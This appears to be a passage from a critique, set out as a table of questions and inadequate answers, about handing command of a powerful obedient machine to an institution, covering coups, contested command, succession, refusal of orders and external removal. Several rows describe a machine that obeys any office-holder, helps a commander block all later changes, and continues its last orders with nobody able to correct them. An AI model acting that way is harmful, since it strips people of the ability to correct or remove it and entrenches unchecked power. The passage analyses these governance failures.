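| How does the machine recognise its commander? | "It obeys whoever holds the office", even after a coup. |
| What does it do if two groups both claim command? | "The rules allow only one commander", as the cardinals' rules did in 1378. |
| What yearly risk of ending does the plan assume, and which past institutions support it? | A risk as low as 1 in 2,850, which 300 years at 90% requires, supported only by famous survivors. |
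| Who takes command if the institution ends? | "It won't end", or a successor whom nobody outside the institution has examined. |
| How likely is a destructive successor, and could a later change remove one? | An estimate that covers only the founders, or a machine that would help any commander block all later changes. |
| Which orders will the machine refuse? | "None." The commander could then cancel every term limit, expiry date and division of power. |
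| Can some of the commanders expel the rest? | "Yes, by a simple majority." |
| Who outside the institution can remove it, and could they still do so once it has the machine? | Nobody, people who also sit on the commanding body, or staff whose only leverage is a threat to leave. |
| Who checks whether it still serves its founding purpose? | "The institution reports on itself", using a measure it can change. |
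| Does every limit still work if people stop ageing? | An end date that depends on the commanders dying or retiring. |
| What does the machine do when it has no valid commander? | "It continues with its last orders", with no time limit and nobody able to correct them. |
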